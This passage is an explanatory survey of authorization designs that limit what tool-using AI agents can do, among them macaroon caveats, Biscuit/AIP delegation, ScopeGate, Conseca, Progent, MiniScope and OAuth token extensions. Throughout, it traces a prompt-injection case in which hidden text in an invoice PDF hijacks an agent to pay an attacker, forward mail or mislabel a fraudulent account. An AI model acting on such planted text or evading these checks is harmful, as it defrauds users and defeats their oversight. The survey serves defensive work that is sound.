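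Semgrep illustrates the benefit with an agent that summarizes quarterly reports and has a capability to read one folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files, but the attempt fails because the agent has no capability to delete anything. This is a worked example for a proposed standard, not a test. Semgrep overstates the protection when it concludes that capabilities can restrict an agent to acting "only for this purpose". In its proposal, the purpose is a line of text for audit logs and for people who approve requests. The server checks only the folder, the operation and the expiry time, so a hijacked agent could read the reports, write a misleading summary and still pass every check.

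### Narrowing a token with macaroons

Attenuation means deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one. The forwarder does this by filtering messages, but it must stay running between the agent and the bank. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without running a forwarder or asking the bank for a new one. The paper compares the token to the cookies that websites use to recognize a browser, with conditions added.

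A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone who has the key can compute the string. Without the key nobody can feasibly compute it, and nobody can work back from the string to the key. The bank chooses a secret key K and computes

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id).

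Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ).

The macaroon contains only the last signature in the chain.

In the invoice case, the bank could issue a macaroon with no caveats to the user's own software. It would consist of id and sig₀ and would permit any payment that the user can make. Before starting the agent, the software adds caveats on the payee, the amount and the expiry:

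- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "payee = supplier A's account on file")
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "amount ≤ 1,200 euros")
- sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, "time < 15:30 on 2 April")

The agent receives id, the text of the three caveats and sig₃. When it orders a payment, the bank uses id to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with sig₃. If they match, the bank checks each caveat against the payment order and pays only if all of them hold.

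Suppose the white text hijacks the agent. If the agent orders a payment to the attacker's account, the signature is valid but the payee caveat fails. The agent might therefore delete that caveat and send the other two. The bank would then compute

HMAC(HMAC(sig₀, "amount ≤ 1,200 euros"), "time < 15:30 on 2 April"),

which does not equal sig₃. To produce the signature that matches the shorter list, the agent would need sig₀, and it has only sig₃. Deleting the last caveat doesn't work either. The matching signature would be sig₂, which served as the key for sig₃, and HMAC doesn't let anyone recover a key from its output. Changing 1,200 to 10,000 fails in the same way.

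The agent can add a caveat, because it has sig₃ and can compute HMAC(sig₃, caveat₄), but this can only further restrict what the token allows. If the agent adds "amount ≤ 10,000 euros", the limit of 1,200 euros still applies, since every caveat has to hold. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally analyzes the design and, according to Birgisson and colleagues, includes complete security proofs for three versions of it.

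The protection works only if the agent never gets the earlier signatures. If the user's software gave the agent the original macaroon and told it to add the caveats itself before paying, the hijacked agent would still have sig₀ and could pay anyone. Software outside the model therefore has to add the caveats before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote.

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief who copied it could use it, but only to pay supplier A. The amount caveat applies to each payment separately, so the agent could pay the supplier 1,200 euros several times before 15:30 unless the bank also keeps count.

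Some conditions are ones that the bank can't check. The user might want it to pay only if the company's accounting service confirms that the invoice is in the books. Macaroons handle this with a third-party caveat:

1. The user's software picks a fresh key. It encrypts the key and the condition together so that only the accounting service can read them, and puts the result in the caveat. It also includes a copy of the key encrypted under the macaroon's current signature.
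2. The agent takes the encrypted condition to the accounting service, which decrypts it and looks for the invoice.
3. If the invoice is there, the service returns a second macaroon. Its signature chain starts from the fresh key, and it can have caveats of its own, such as an expiry time a few seconds away.
4. The agent's software ties the second macaroon to the first, so that nobody who receives it can reuse it elsewhere, and sends both to the bank.
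5. The bank can recompute every signature in the first chain, so it can decrypt its copy of the fresh key and verify the second macaroon.

The bank and the accounting service never have to deal with each other. A hijacked agent can't skip the confirmation, because it can't remove the caveat.

All this takes little computation. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took about 3 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. A slide deck by Neil Madden (2024) shows how macaroons can work as OAuth tokens, with the earliest expiry time in the chain taking effect, but lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

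### Passing authority to sub-agents

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. A simple rule keeps this from expanding anyone's authority: a child's actions, resources, budget and lifetime never exceed the parent's. For a parent p and a child c,

actions(c) ⊆ actions(p), resources(c) ⊆ resources(p), budget(c) ≤ budget(p), expiry(c) ≤ expiry(p).

If this holds at every step, an agent at the end of a long chain can do only what the user permitted at the start. But the rule limits each child separately, so five children with 1,200 euros each could spend 6,000 between them unless something tracks their shared budget.

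In the invoice case, the assistant might start a sub-agent to find the invoice, with permission only to read the mailbox for ten minutes. The white text hijacks this sub-agent, which can't make payments or send mail. But the parent assistant reads the sub-agent's report, and if the report contains the attacker's instructions, they may hijack the parent, which can pay. In Miller's terms, the sub-agent has no permission to make payments but may get the authority through its parent. The delegation rule limits what a sub-agent can do with its own credentials, but doesn't stop it from influencing the parent through its report.

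Macaroons can enforce the rule, since a parent can add caveats before passing its token to a child. But only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K, and anyone who has K can also make a macaroon with no caveats. This works for a bank that checks its own tokens, but it is awkward when a task passes through several companies' servers and each wants to verify the chain for itself.

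Public-key signatures avoid the difficulty because one key makes the signature and another, which can be public, checks it. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version of macaroons that uses these signatures. Each party makes a new pair of keys for the recipient, signs a statement that gives the new pair part of its own authority, and gives the recipient the new private key. Biscuit, a later token format, also uses public-key signatures. Prakash (2026) describes it in *AIP* as a chain of signed blocks that holders can add to but not remove from. The blocks state their conditions in Datalog, a small logic language. A condition might require the requested tool to be either search or browse.

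Prakash builds the Agent Identity Protocol, or AIP, on Biscuit. The first block sets the limits for the whole chain, including how many times agents may delegate. Each later block records who is delegating to whom, narrows the permissions, and must include a reason. In one example, the root grants an orchestrating agent every tool and a budget of 5 dollars. The orchestrator grants a research agent search and browsing and a budget of 50 cents, and the research agent grants a short-lived helper search and a budget of 10 cents. The verifier evaluates all the blocks together and rejects the token if any block exceeds the limits of the one before it.

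| | Macaroon | Biscuit | AIP, chained form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | The service that issued it | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the public key |
| Who can narrow it | Any holder | Any holder | Any holder, up to the depth limit |
| How it states conditions | In any form the service supports | In Datalog | In Datalog, with three levels of complexity |
| How a verifier finds an agent's key | Not applicable | Not defined | From a web address or the agent's identifier |
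| Record of the result | None | None | Optional, signed by the agent |

AIP also has a compact form for a single step, which a holder can't narrow without a new token from the issuer.

Macaroon caveats can express time limits, as several of Birgisson and colleagues' examples do, and a service can define a caveat on the amount just as easily. Prakash is therefore wrong to argue that caveats are too simple to express time limits, and the same argument about budgets is weak. The advantage of Biscuit and AIP over macaroons is that other parties can verify the chain.

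Prakash tested AIP with 600 forbidden uses of tokens, 100 in each of six categories, such as using a tool that the token didn't cover, presenting an expired token, or altering a character in a token. AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the categories, but they have no depth limit and no field for a reason, so agents could delegate too many times or without explaining why. When an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated a task to another, AIP added only about 2.4 milliseconds to a total of 2.7 seconds.

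The 100% rejection rate can't be compared with the attack success rates for hijacked agents, because Prakash tested whether the verifier applies its own rules. Prakash states that the protocol doesn't address an agent that misuses permissions it has. Requiring a reason doesn't stop such an agent, since the protocol accepts any text.

How much AIP would help in the invoice case depends on what the developer writes in the token. Prakash recommends the simplest level of conditions as the default for all deployments. That level covers which tools an agent may use, its budget, the depth of delegation and the expiry time, but not whom the agent may pay. With a valid token for the payment tool and a budget of 1,200 euros, the hijacked agent could send the money to the attacker's account. The more complex levels allow a condition on the payee, as macaroons do, but someone has to know the task needs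 one and add it.

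## Who decides what a task may touch?

A condition on the payee stops the fraudulent payment only if somebody writes it. The company that runs the assistant could write it, but doesn't know about the March invoice. The user knows about the invoice but wants to type only one sentence. A language model could turn that sentence into precise rules, provided nobody tricks the model first. Some widely used agent software also has no place for such a condition unless the developer adds one.

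### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

A developer who builds an agent gives it a list of tools. If the list includes a payment tool, the agent can order payments. The list doesn't determine whether the agent may call that tool with particular arguments, such as 10,000 euros and an unknown account. The software usually checks that the amount is a number and the account is text, but the attacker's account number passes that check, just as supplier A's does.

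*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a June 2026 audit of public source code, examined how three toolkits handle this. A "capability gate" here is the list of tools offered to an agent, not an unforgeable reference. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

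By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't compare the values in a tool call with a policy before running it. LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, checks the shape of the arguments and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose which actions to offer and restrict the key that the agent uses, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's.

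The audit has one author and covers default settings at fixed versions. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and LangChain has an optional step for human approval. Stripe's own servers may also check more than the public code does. The audit therefore shows that these toolkits leave the check to developers, but not how many developers add it. Developers who run low-cost models have the most reason to add it. In a separate test by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

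### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a reference monitor that sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model. Suppose its policy for the invoice task lists four tools: searching mail, reading mail, sending mail and making payments. The only permitted payee is supplier A's account on file, the only permitted recipient of mail is the accountant, and the ceiling for a payment is 1,200 euros. ScopeGate puts every tool call through these checks:

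1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. If the white text makes the agent call a tool that exports the whole mailbox, ScopeGate refuses.
2. **Authorization.** Restricted arguments must have permitted values. The payment to the attacker's account fails here, and so does a message to the outside address.
3. **Money.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so the agent can't send supplier A 10,000 euros.
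4. **Idempotency.** A payment needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognize a repeat of the same order. Trusted software has to supply the key, not the model.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses everything that hasn't passed all the other checks, and it also refuses if the checking code crashes.

The fourth check only confirms that a key exists. If the trusted software issues one key for the whole task, the bank can ignore a second payment. If it issues a new key for every call, a hijacked agent can pay supplier A 1,200 euros over and over.

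An early version of the third check wrongly accepted NaN, a special value that computers use for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is greater than something comes out false, so NaN never registered as above the ceiling.

After that fix, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again, and it allowed ten legitimate calls. Like Prakash's tests of AIP, these tests show that a program applies its rules, but they can't show that anyone will write the right rules.

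### Rules that an operator writes in advance

Mellafe Zuvic says the operator, the company that runs the agent, should write the policy. No part of the policy may come from any model's output, even indirectly, and it must stay fixed for the whole conversation. An attacker who controls the agent then cannot change it.

But the operator writes the rules before the user makes a request. A company might list its forty approved suppliers and set a payment limit of 5,000 euros. The white text could no longer get money sent to a stranger, but a dishonest supplier A could still use it to collect 5,000 euros instead of 1,200. To get the tighter policy from the example, the user would have to enter the payee and the amount in a form. That is reasonable for payments, but for a request like "sort out my inbox", filling in the form would take longer than sorting the inbox.

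*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) argues that a design should be judged by its false refusals and its burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops. By that standard, an operator's rules work well for narrow, repetitive jobs and badly for a general assistant.

### Rules that a model writes from trusted text

A language model can write rules for each task, provided that an attacker can't influence the model. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a prototype called Conseca that works this way. The developer first decides which information to trust, such as the user's request, the date and the address book. A model reads only that information and the tool descriptions, then writes a rule for each tool with a reason in plain language. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules. If the code refuses a call,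 it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model banned deletion and allowed the agent to send mail only to addresses at the user's company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. In the invoice case, the model would receive the request and the bank's list of saved payees, but not the PDF, and could write rules as strict as those in the ScopeGate example. If the user had left out the amount, though, it would appear only in the PDF, and the rules would have to leave it unspecified.

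The developer's choice of what to trust matters a great deal. The prototype trusted the names of files on the user's machine. Suppliers name the PDFs they send, so an attachment the user saved last month could bring a supplier's words into the trusted text.

On 20 office tasks, the agent completed 14.0 on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. Some failures happened because the rules forbade a harmless step that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent got stuck.

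Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail into categories. With Conseca, it forwarded them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used one planted message and an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it illustrates the idea but provides little evidence about determined attackers.

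It also gives an example where the idea fails. If a user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", a model that isn't allowed to read the email can't write rules for those tasks.

### Rules that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rules change as the agent learns more. Their system works as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and anything without a matching rule fails.
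2. The agent issues a tool call, and ordinary code checks it against the rules.
3. The model decides whether the rules might need an update. It sees which call the agent made but not the result, so planted text in the result can't influence this decision.
4. If an update might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
5. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, the new rules take effect immediately. Otherwise somebody has to approve them.

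If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

for the proposed rules P′. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack, which need approval because they allow new calls. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, and this change takes effect without approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes a rule for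 sending mail, the solver detects that the rule would allow new calls.

Progent can therefore handle a task that Conseca can't, by interrupting a person. It still depends on good initial rules. Suppose supplier A's account number isn't available to the model at the start, and the model writes a rule that allows payments to any account. After reading the white text, it might narrow the rule to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver would correctly accept this change because the old rule already allowed that payment.

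### Who approves an expansion

If the model that reads the white text can also widen the policy, the policy gives no protection, because text that can get a model to order a payment can also get it to permit the payment first. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular and bans models from writing policy for this reason. Adding a second model doesn't solve the problem if it reads the same text.

Progent addresses this by requiring approval before the agent's permissions can expand. A setting determines whether it rejects every expansion, asks a person, or accepts every expansion. Shi and colleagues used the last setting in most of their tests to simulate a careless user. Progent still stopped most attacks, but monotonic confinement guarantees nothing when every expansion is approved, so those results mainly reflect how well the policy-writing model resisted the planted text. Narisetty and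 colleagues make the same distinction in their comparison of defences, noting that Progent's check is deterministic but a language model writes the policy.

In another test, people reviewed the expansions, and Shi and colleagues assumed these reviewers had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address. Real users will fall somewhere between these reviewers and careless ones.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish using outside information to choose within a grant from using it to enlarge the grant. If the user has allowed a message to Alice, a trusted directory can supply her address. But copying in Bob because a document says to would be a new disclosure, which the document has no authority to approve. Restricting a source to short answers doesn't change this, because even a "yes" can release a confidential draft if the question is whether the draft is approved. The user can, however,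 grant some leeway in advance, for example by letting a manager's to-do list trigger actions from a short approved set.

### A solver that picks the smallest permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services already offer and look for the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. Their system, MiniScope, first collects from public documentation which operations each scope permits. The agent then submits a plan, and a solver chooses scopes to

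minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. At least one selected scope must cover each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

Suppose a mail service has a scope for reading that allows 20 operations, one for sending that allows 2, and one for full access that allows 60. The invoice task needs to search, open and send. Reading plus sending allows 22 operations and full access allows 60, so the solver picks reading plus sending. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorized by more than one scope, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total.

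MiniScope then asks the user to refuse the scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. It keeps the user's real tokens away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that the approved scopes cover. The solver and the checks added 1–6% to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues used language models instead of the solver, the proprietary models found the optimal set 70–83% of the time and the open-weight models 20–34%.

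The solver also found excess permissions in commercial products. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations, although its tools needed only 32. It could change and delete mail even though it was advertised as read-only. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

MiniScope's weak point is its cost function, which counts operations and so treats reading a label and deleting a mailbox as equally serious. It also ignores how much data an operation reaches. For example, Google Calendar has one scope for reading events in general and another for reading only public events, and MiniScope ranks the public one as broader because it permits more operations. A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes tasks for which either of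 two permissions is enough and neither includes the other. MiniScope's cost function picks one, but someone who cares about privacy might prefer the other.

The larger problem in the invoice example is that MiniScope would stop neither of the attacker's demands. The legitimate plan already needs permission to pay and to send mail, and MiniScope doesn't check whom the agent pays or writes to. It would only stop actions that need other permissions, such as deleting the invoice afterwards to hide the evidence. Zhu and colleagues openly accept this limitation because they expect users who had to approve every recipient would soon approve everything without reading.

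| Who writes the rules | What has to be trustworthy | Payment to the attacker's account | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, in advance (ScopeGate) | The operator's lists | Blocked | Rules fit the company better than the task |
| Model, from trusted text (Conseca) | The choice of trusted text and the model's judgement | Blocked if the model fixed the payee | Some tasks fail |
| Model, with updates (Progent) | The first rules and the approver | Blocked if the first rules fixed the payee and nobody approves a change | Interruptions |
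| Solver, from the agent's plan (MiniScope) | The service's documentation and the user's answers | Goes through | Interruptions, and no limits on arguments |

### Choosing a less intrusive plan

MiniScope takes the plan as given, so a wasteful plan gets every permission it needs. One plan for finding the March invoice searches for supplier A's name and opens one attachment. Another uploads the whole month's mail to an outside document-reading service. Both plans work, and a perfect solver would correctly classify the upload as necessary to the second.

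Zhou and Zhang therefore want the search for least privilege to begin with the plan. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, and let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires. With G as the grant, the planner looks for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

If several plans qualify, the planner compares how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs to run and how much it requires of the user. If none qualifies, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a more modest result or ask what the user meant. Some plans are hard to rank, for instance when one reads sensitive files locally and another sends less sensitive files to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs.

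Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the least powerful tool a task needs unless prompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. People also grant more permissions than necessary. The paper cites an analysis of cloud systems which found that accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

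A plan that uses few permissions helps only if the software turns it into limits before the agent reads untrusted text. After a hijack, the attacker chooses the plan, so only those limits restrict what the agent can do.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

All these designs face the objection that nobody can fully predict at the start what an agent will need. Rules set that early break legitimate tasks if they are too strict and leave room for an attacker if they are too loose.

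Zhou and Zhang reply that finding out what a task needs often takes less access than doing the task. They propose staged authorization, in which the agent first gets permission for limited exploration, then uses what it learns to look for a plan within the permissions it already has. If it needs more access, it makes a separate request, which the user can judge on its own.

In the invoice case, the agent would start with permission to search and read mail but not to send anything or pay anyone. If it then proposed paying 1,200 euros to the account on file and mailing the receipt to the accountant, the software could approve both steps without asking the user, who had already requested them.

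The white text would hijack the agent during exploration, however, so the attacker would write the plan. A payment to a different account would exceed the grant and trigger a request to the user. The hijacked agent might describe the new account as "supplier A's updated bank details", which is believable because suppliers do change banks. Software outside the model should therefore write the request from the tool call, so that the attacker doesn't write it, and state that the account differs from the one on file. The user could still make the wrong decision.

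The agent must also be unable to send data out while it explores. An agent that can read the mailbox and open arbitrary web addresses can leak the mail through the addresses it opens, without sending a message.

### How often users have to decide

People who see many permission requests tend to stop reading them. Tsai and Bagdasarian point to research on smartphones, where constant confirmation tired users and led them to grant too much. Agent products have made different compromises about when to ask. When Zhu and colleagues surveyed them in late 2025, Claude asked before every call to a custom tool server, Codex asked only before riskier actions, and ready-made connectors asked once, when the user set them up.

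To estimate the burden MiniScope puts on users, Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate three months of Gmail requests, about 500 in all, and simulated users with different habits. They report that 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user. That is 90 to 300 prompts, or roughly one to three a day, for mail alone. One simulated user would have seen four times as many prompts if asked about every operation separately. Another always chose "always allow" and saw no prompts after the first few requests, because by then the agent had every permission it would ask for.

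Progent's figure looks much better, with only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needing approval. But a task can involve several updates. If each task had ten, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, the user would face at least one question in 46% of tasks. The 6% is also low partly because the solver counts an update that changes nothing as a narrowing, which needs no approval. Shi and colleagues also allowed all harmless read-only tools from the start in their main AgentDojo tests, which leaves fewer expansions to approve.

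Neither figure measures how real people respond, which matters most for security. If a user rejects 50 fraudulent requests and approves the next one, the attack still succeeds.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold, and treating related calls as one decision. The user's original request can cover both the payment to supplier A and the receipt. An approval prompt would then appear only when the agent tries something the user didn't ask for. These prompts would be rare, so the user would have more reason to read them.

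### From an approved policy to a token

The conditions in an approved policy may not reach the service that carries it out. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient. The system then obtains a token for the mail service that permits sending mail but includes neither condition. The service would therefore deliver any message to anyone, even though it checks the token properly.

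*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces this to the design of scopes, which specify a type of operation but not its arguments. A spending limit only partly solves the problem, since a $500 limit would still let an agent pay $499 when the user said $100.

Zhou and Zhang state what a faithful translation requires. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects these permit. The function α describes those effects in the policy's own terms, such as "payment to supplier A". The condition is

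α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Allowed(P),

where Allowed(P) contains the effects that the policy allows. An implementation may be stricter than the policy, which costs some usefulness, but it must never be looser. The bank token from the invoice case, good for any payments up to 10,000 euros a day, fails this condition if the policy allows only the one payment to supplier A.

To apply α, somebody has to know what each tool does. A tool named "send receipt" might also pass a copy to an archiving company. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. Developers would have to keep the contracts up to date, since a tool can start sending data somewhere new without a change to its name or arguments.

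A reference monitor can restore the lost conditions by checking the payee before the order is sent to the bank, but only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. MiniScope blocks one other way by withholding the real tokens from the agent. When Progent runs as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools, it can't block calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls don't pass through it. If an agent can run shell commands and finds the bank token in a file, it can contact the bank directly. The bank would then enforce only the limits in the token, so the token has to include the payee and the amount.

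## Can a token be tied to what the user asked for?

OAuth scopes leave out details such as the payee and the amount, so engineers have extended OAuth to let a token include them. Such a token would block the attacker's payment in the invoice case, provided the details come from the user. In several designs the agent supplies them, so a hijacked agent can enter whatever the attacker wants.

### Payment details instead of a scope

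Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a 2023 extension to OAuth by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets software request permission with a structured description instead of a scope. The description consists of JSON objects, which are sets of named fields. Each object has a type, and the service decides which other fields go with that type. For the March invoice, the assistant's software could send the bank this request:

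```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00" },
    "creditorName": "Supplier A",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "the account on file" },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "March invoice"
  }
]
```

The bank can show these details to the user and, once the user approves, issue a token that includes them. The bank can then refuse any order with a different payee or amount.

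The standard defines the format of the details but not where they come from. As with the caveats in a macaroon, trusted software has to fill them in before the agent opens the PDF. If the model fills them in after the PDF is opened, they may include the attacker's account, and the user would have to spot the fraud on the approval screen.

### Tokens that record who is acting

With token exchange (RFC 8693), a program exchanges one token for another at an authorization server. The new token can carry fewer permissions or be meant for a different service, and it can name both the user and the agent acting for them. The standard doesn't specify what a service should do with those names, as Goswami (2025) notes in *Agentic JWT*. According to the draft *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), other ways of obtaining a token don't define an equivalent field for the agent, so services still have no common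 way to record that an agent is acting for someone.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard from July, covers requests after they enter a company. A payment order may pass through many programs at a bank, and a compromised program could change it. In the draft, the entry point swaps the customer's access token for a signed token that lasts minutes at most and works only inside the company. The new token contains details that must stay the same as the request moves between programs. In the draft's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, and the token records the action, the stock and the quantity.

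These details match a user's request much more closely than a scope does, but the entry point takes them from the incoming call. If a hijacked agent orders a payment to the attacker's account, the bank will copy that account into the transaction token and protect it from tampering all the way through. The draft guards against attackers inside the bank's systems, so it doesn't stop the one in the invoice case, who is outside them.

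*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual proposal that builds on this draft, adds information about agents. One field identifies the user and another the agent that obtained the original access token, and neither changes during the transaction. A third records the current agent, the first agent and the number of handovers between agents. A bank could use these fields to set a lower limit for agents, or to refuse orders that have passed through too many of them. But a hijacked agent keeps its identity, so it could still make any payment the bank accepts from agents.

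### Why a secret key doesn't stop a hijacked agent

OAuth's usual protection against token theft is DPoP (RFC 9449), short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The agent's software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one when it requests a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every later request, the software signs a short statement that includes the time, the web address and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who copies the token can't sign new statements without the private key.

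The software around the model signs a hijacked agent's requests like any others, so the agent doesn't need to steal the key. The signed statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, where an order normally lists the payee and the amount.

### A new token for every tool call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a separate token for each tool call. The system has a wrapper around the agent's MCP tools, a policy engine that issues the tokens, and a gateway that checks them before it forwards a call. All three are outside the model. The developer writes the policy. In the example policy for a tool called send_money, each token expires after 30 seconds and allows one call.

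The policy engine signs every token, so the agent can't alter it. For the payment to supplier A, the fields would look like this:

| Field | Value for the March invoice |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique number |
| Agent | The user's assistant |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Transfers from the bank account |
| Declared intent | pay_bill |
| Session | The one that began with the user's request |
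| Trust score when issued | At least 0.8 |
| Time of issue and expiry | 30 seconds apart |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | A valid token for checking the balance |
| Groups for exclusion rules | financial_write |
| Audit reference | A link to the logged decision |

Before it issues the token, the policy engine checks seven conditions in order:

1. The system has not sandboxed the agent, meaning cut it off after suspicious behaviour.
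2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments have acceptable provenance, which is a record of which source a value came from. For send_money, the protected argument is the recipient.
4. The declared intent is on the tool's list of permitted intents. For send_money the list contains pay_bill and send_payment.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after refused calls, meets the tool's threshold.
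6. The agent already holds a valid token, from the same session, for each prerequisite.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds. A developer might, for example, forbid an agent to hold access to customer records together with a tool for sending mail outside the company.

The agent gets a token only if every condition holds. It presents the token with its call, and the gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is unexpired and unrevoked, that its budget isn't used up, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the action and resource match the call. Issuing a token took a median of about 67 microseconds and verifying one took about 80, so using a fresh token for every call adds negligible delay compared with the time a model takes to respond.

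In a normal run of the invoice task, the agent checks the balance, looks up supplier A's account in the bank's saved payees and asks to pay it. If the developer has marked the saved payees as trusted, the recipient meets the third condition. The agent gets its token and has 30 seconds to make one payment. In the attacked run, the recipient's account number appears only in the PDF, which the policy treats as untrusted, so the third condition fails and the bank never receives the order.

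The same policy would let the hijacked agent send supplier A 10,000 euros, because it protects the recipient but not the amount. The agent could probably also pay supplier A twice by requesting another token, since none of the seven conditions depends on earlier payments. A developer could fix the first problem by protecting the amount too, since the user stated it, and the second by limiting the number of payments per session.

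The token also has no field for the recipient. The policy engine checks the recipient when issuing the token, but the gateway compares only the action and the resource. The design therefore depends on the wrapper to forward exactly the call that the policy engine approved. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the wrapper is trustworthy and that the agent can't get around it. Still, a bank that received such a token directly couldn't tell from it whom the user wanted to pay.

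### The agent declares its own intent

The fourth condition is the weakest, because the model supplies the declared intent. In the benchmark tests, the software added the permitted intents to each tool's description so that the model could choose one. A hijacked agent would choose pay_bill, which is arguably accurate, since the attacker's payment is also a response to a bill.

The list of permitted intents also belongs to the tool and stays the same whatever the user requests. If the user had only asked for a summary of the invoice, the agent could still declare pay_bill, and the fourth condition would hold.

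Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that the declaration doesn't show that the agent will behave well. They use it to tie each token to a single approved purpose, so that the agent can't reuse the token for another. That makes the logs more informative, but it does little against an agent that can declare a different purpose and request a new token. The lower attack success rates they measured are probably due much more to the other conditions, especially the one on provenance.

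A label would be more useful if trusted software chose it from the user's request before the agent read anything else. If the user asked for a summary of an invoice, the software could set the session's intent to "summarize", and the policy engine would refuse every payment. But if the user asked to pay the invoice, the software would set the intent to pay_bill, and the policy engine would still allow a payment to anyone.

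### What a machine can check

Designers record the user's intent as free text, a label from a fixed list, or the exact fields of an operation. How much a program can verify depends heavily on the format.

Free text preserves the most detail from the user's request, but a program can check very little of it. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, puts a hash of the user's original instruction in the token, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm what the instruction was, but not whether the agent followed it, because the hash of "pay supplier A's March invoice" is the same whichever account the agent pays.

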